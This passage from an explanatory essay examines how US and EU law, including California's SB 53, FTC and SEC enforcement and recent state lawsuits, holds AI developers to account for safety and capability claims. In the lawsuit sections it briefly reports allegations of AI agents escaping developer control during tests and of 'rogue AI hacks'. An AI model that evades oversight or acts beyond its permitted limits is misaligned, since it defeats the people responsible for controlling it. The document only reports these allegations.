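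Liability also gives companies a reason to keep safety concerns out of writing. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. In such a case, an employee's written warning could become the company's most damaging document. A company can respond by fixing the problem or by discouraging employees from putting warnings in writing.

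This is one reason OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers attracted so much attention. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company announced the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 9 October 2026. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

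The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Evaluators need candid information from a developer's staff, and the developer has a legitimate interest in controlling which secrets are shared outside the company. To judge whether OpenAI's response was fair, an outsider would have to see the messages, the policy and how the company had treated similar breaches by people who didn't work on safety. Whether or not it was fair, if employees believe that speaking frankly with an evaluator can get them fired, they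 will tell the next evaluator less, and the next system card may look better than it should.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects some employees who report a developer for making materially false statements about its safety framework, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for certain staff. The rules mainly cover reports to authorities and within the company, so they may not cover a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law's definition of catastrophic risk sets too high a bar, because an employee would need more than a good-faith concern to be protected.

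### When a slogan becomes a false statement

American courts generally don't punish puffery, which is vague praise that no reasonable buyer or investor would rely on as fact. "The world's most intelligent and aligned model" is probably puffery, because OpenAI didn't tie it to any test. But "unintended outcomes 89% less often" is a factual claim that evidence can contradict.

The surrounding material can change how a court reads a slogan. In 2000 a federal appeals court found that the pizza chain Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a misleading statement of fact when the company used it beside specific comparisons with a rival's sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because the rival had not shown that the comparisons affected what people bought. An AI developer that prints a slogan above a table of scores similarly risks having a court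 treat the slogan as a statement of fact.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US ban on deceptive selling. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so a misleading headline can be deceptive even if the small print is accurate. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For example, a software engineer may know that a harness affects a score, but an ordinary subscriber probably doesn't.

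Companies also need evidence for a factual claim before they make it. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general text found 53% accuracy. The Workado case resembles a dispute over an inflated benchmark score, but few gaps at frontier launches come close to 45 points.

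The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has pursued what it calls "AI washing", or false claims about the use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. The SEC said Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in AI models that chose investments. In 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million, alleging that people typed in the orders the app supposedly placed automatically.

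Those companies lacked the technology they advertised. A frontier developer has the technology, so a case against it would more likely concern claims about how well a model works or how safe it is. Investors who sue for ordinary securities fraud must also show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Opinions have some protection, but under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. "We believe the risk is low" could therefore be misleading if the company had run no relevant tests or had ignored bad results.

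The rules become stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. If the registration statement it files with the SEC, which includes the prospectus, contains a material falsehood or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from misleading, buyers can sue without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't. The law that protects many forecasts by listed companies doesn't cover initial public offerings.

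Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, as Fortune reported that month. Its lawyers now have a reason to describe dangers fully, because investors will find it much harder to sue over a risk that the prospectus disclosed. They have less reason to state how likely each risk is, so readers can infer little about how worried the company is from a long list of warnings in its prospectus. A forecast that might have no consequences on a podcast also needs more care when investors are deciding whether to buy shares.

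### What California forbids

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that its models pose or about how it manages that risk (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A large developer also must not mislead people about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework", the safety policy that the law requires it to publish and follow.

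The law exempts "a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so the exemption doesn't cover a claim that an executive sincerely believed but no careful person would have, or one that sounded reasonable but that the executive knew was false. The exemption, which lawmakers added by amendment, protects an honest assessment that later tests overturn, such as a precautionary classification of a model that turns out to be harmless.

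The ban is narrow because of how the law defines catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* gives the definition as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An inflated coding score falls outside this definition, as do most statements a developer might make about its agents' ordinary mistakes.

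Within those limits, the wording covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. A developer that invented a catastrophic danger to get attention would be making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. This would be hard to prove, because a careful company would say only that it could not rule the danger out.

The law also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. A system card can satisfy this duty. Google's three-week delay in publishing a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break the law today. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

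These duties partly address a worry that commenters raised under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If companies can be fined for false statements about catastrophic risk but not for silence, they may say nothing. One commenter thought the rule was still worthwhile as long as the law also required companies to make sufficiently detailed statements. SB 53 requires summaries, but how detailed they must be will depend on how California applies the law.

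The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets penalties by severity, up to $1 million per violation, and lets only the state's attorney general sue. At an annualised revenue of $30 billion, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 18 minutes. An official finding would probably matter more than the fine, because it would embarrass the company and other plaintiffs could use it.

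### Complaints so far

In an early test of SB 53, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of failing to follow its own safety framework, which would violate the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A developer chooses its own framework, can change it, and only has to follow it and be honest about it. This freedom also makes the law hard to enforce, because a developer can use vague terms in its framework and then argue about what they mean.

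The Hugging Face attack exposed a different gap, because SB 53 did not cover it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. The title page of Attorney General Rob Bonta's 16 November complaint against OpenAI cited the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute rather than SB 53.

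The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and isn't limited to catastrophes. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had told the public about only 27. The difference alone doesn't prove deception, but it would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list, or if the unpublished incidents were more serious than the published ones.

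In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. Pointing to the same problem at other laboratories is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless. It doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI promised more oversight than it provided, which depends on what the company said and did.

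The state wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, so the cost depends on what counts as one. If the court counted 80 incidents, the maximum would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted a million Californians who had read a misleading promise, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also asks for any profits from the alleged violations and for orders that would change how OpenAI works.

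Four days earlier, advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Medicare breach and the false police tip among its examples. Private groups can't collect SB 53's penalties, so they need another law to bring a developer to court. Florida is using its own consumer law, which carries penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The allegations in these complaints are unproven, and no court seems to have ruled yet on what SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers.

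### Checks before and after release

Lawsuits over a launch claim come months after the claim has had its effect. A government could test a model before the launch, but current rules give it little power to require this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research group, describes California's SB 53 as a law that relies on developers to assess their own models and disclose the evidence, and then lets public bodies verify their claims. The report adds that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

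Federal review before release is voluntary. When OpenAI launched Astra, Greg Brockman told reporters that the US government had asked for no changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the review expressly excludes any power to approve a model in advance. A customer who took Brockman's remark as official approval would have misunderstood it, even if the remark was accurate.

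The European Union has stronger powers, but they start later. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, and demand access to it, if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer complies with the law or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can also fine a developer that gives it misleading information. It can use its evaluation powers only once the model is on the market, so European customers may be relying on a launch claim before the Commission can test it.
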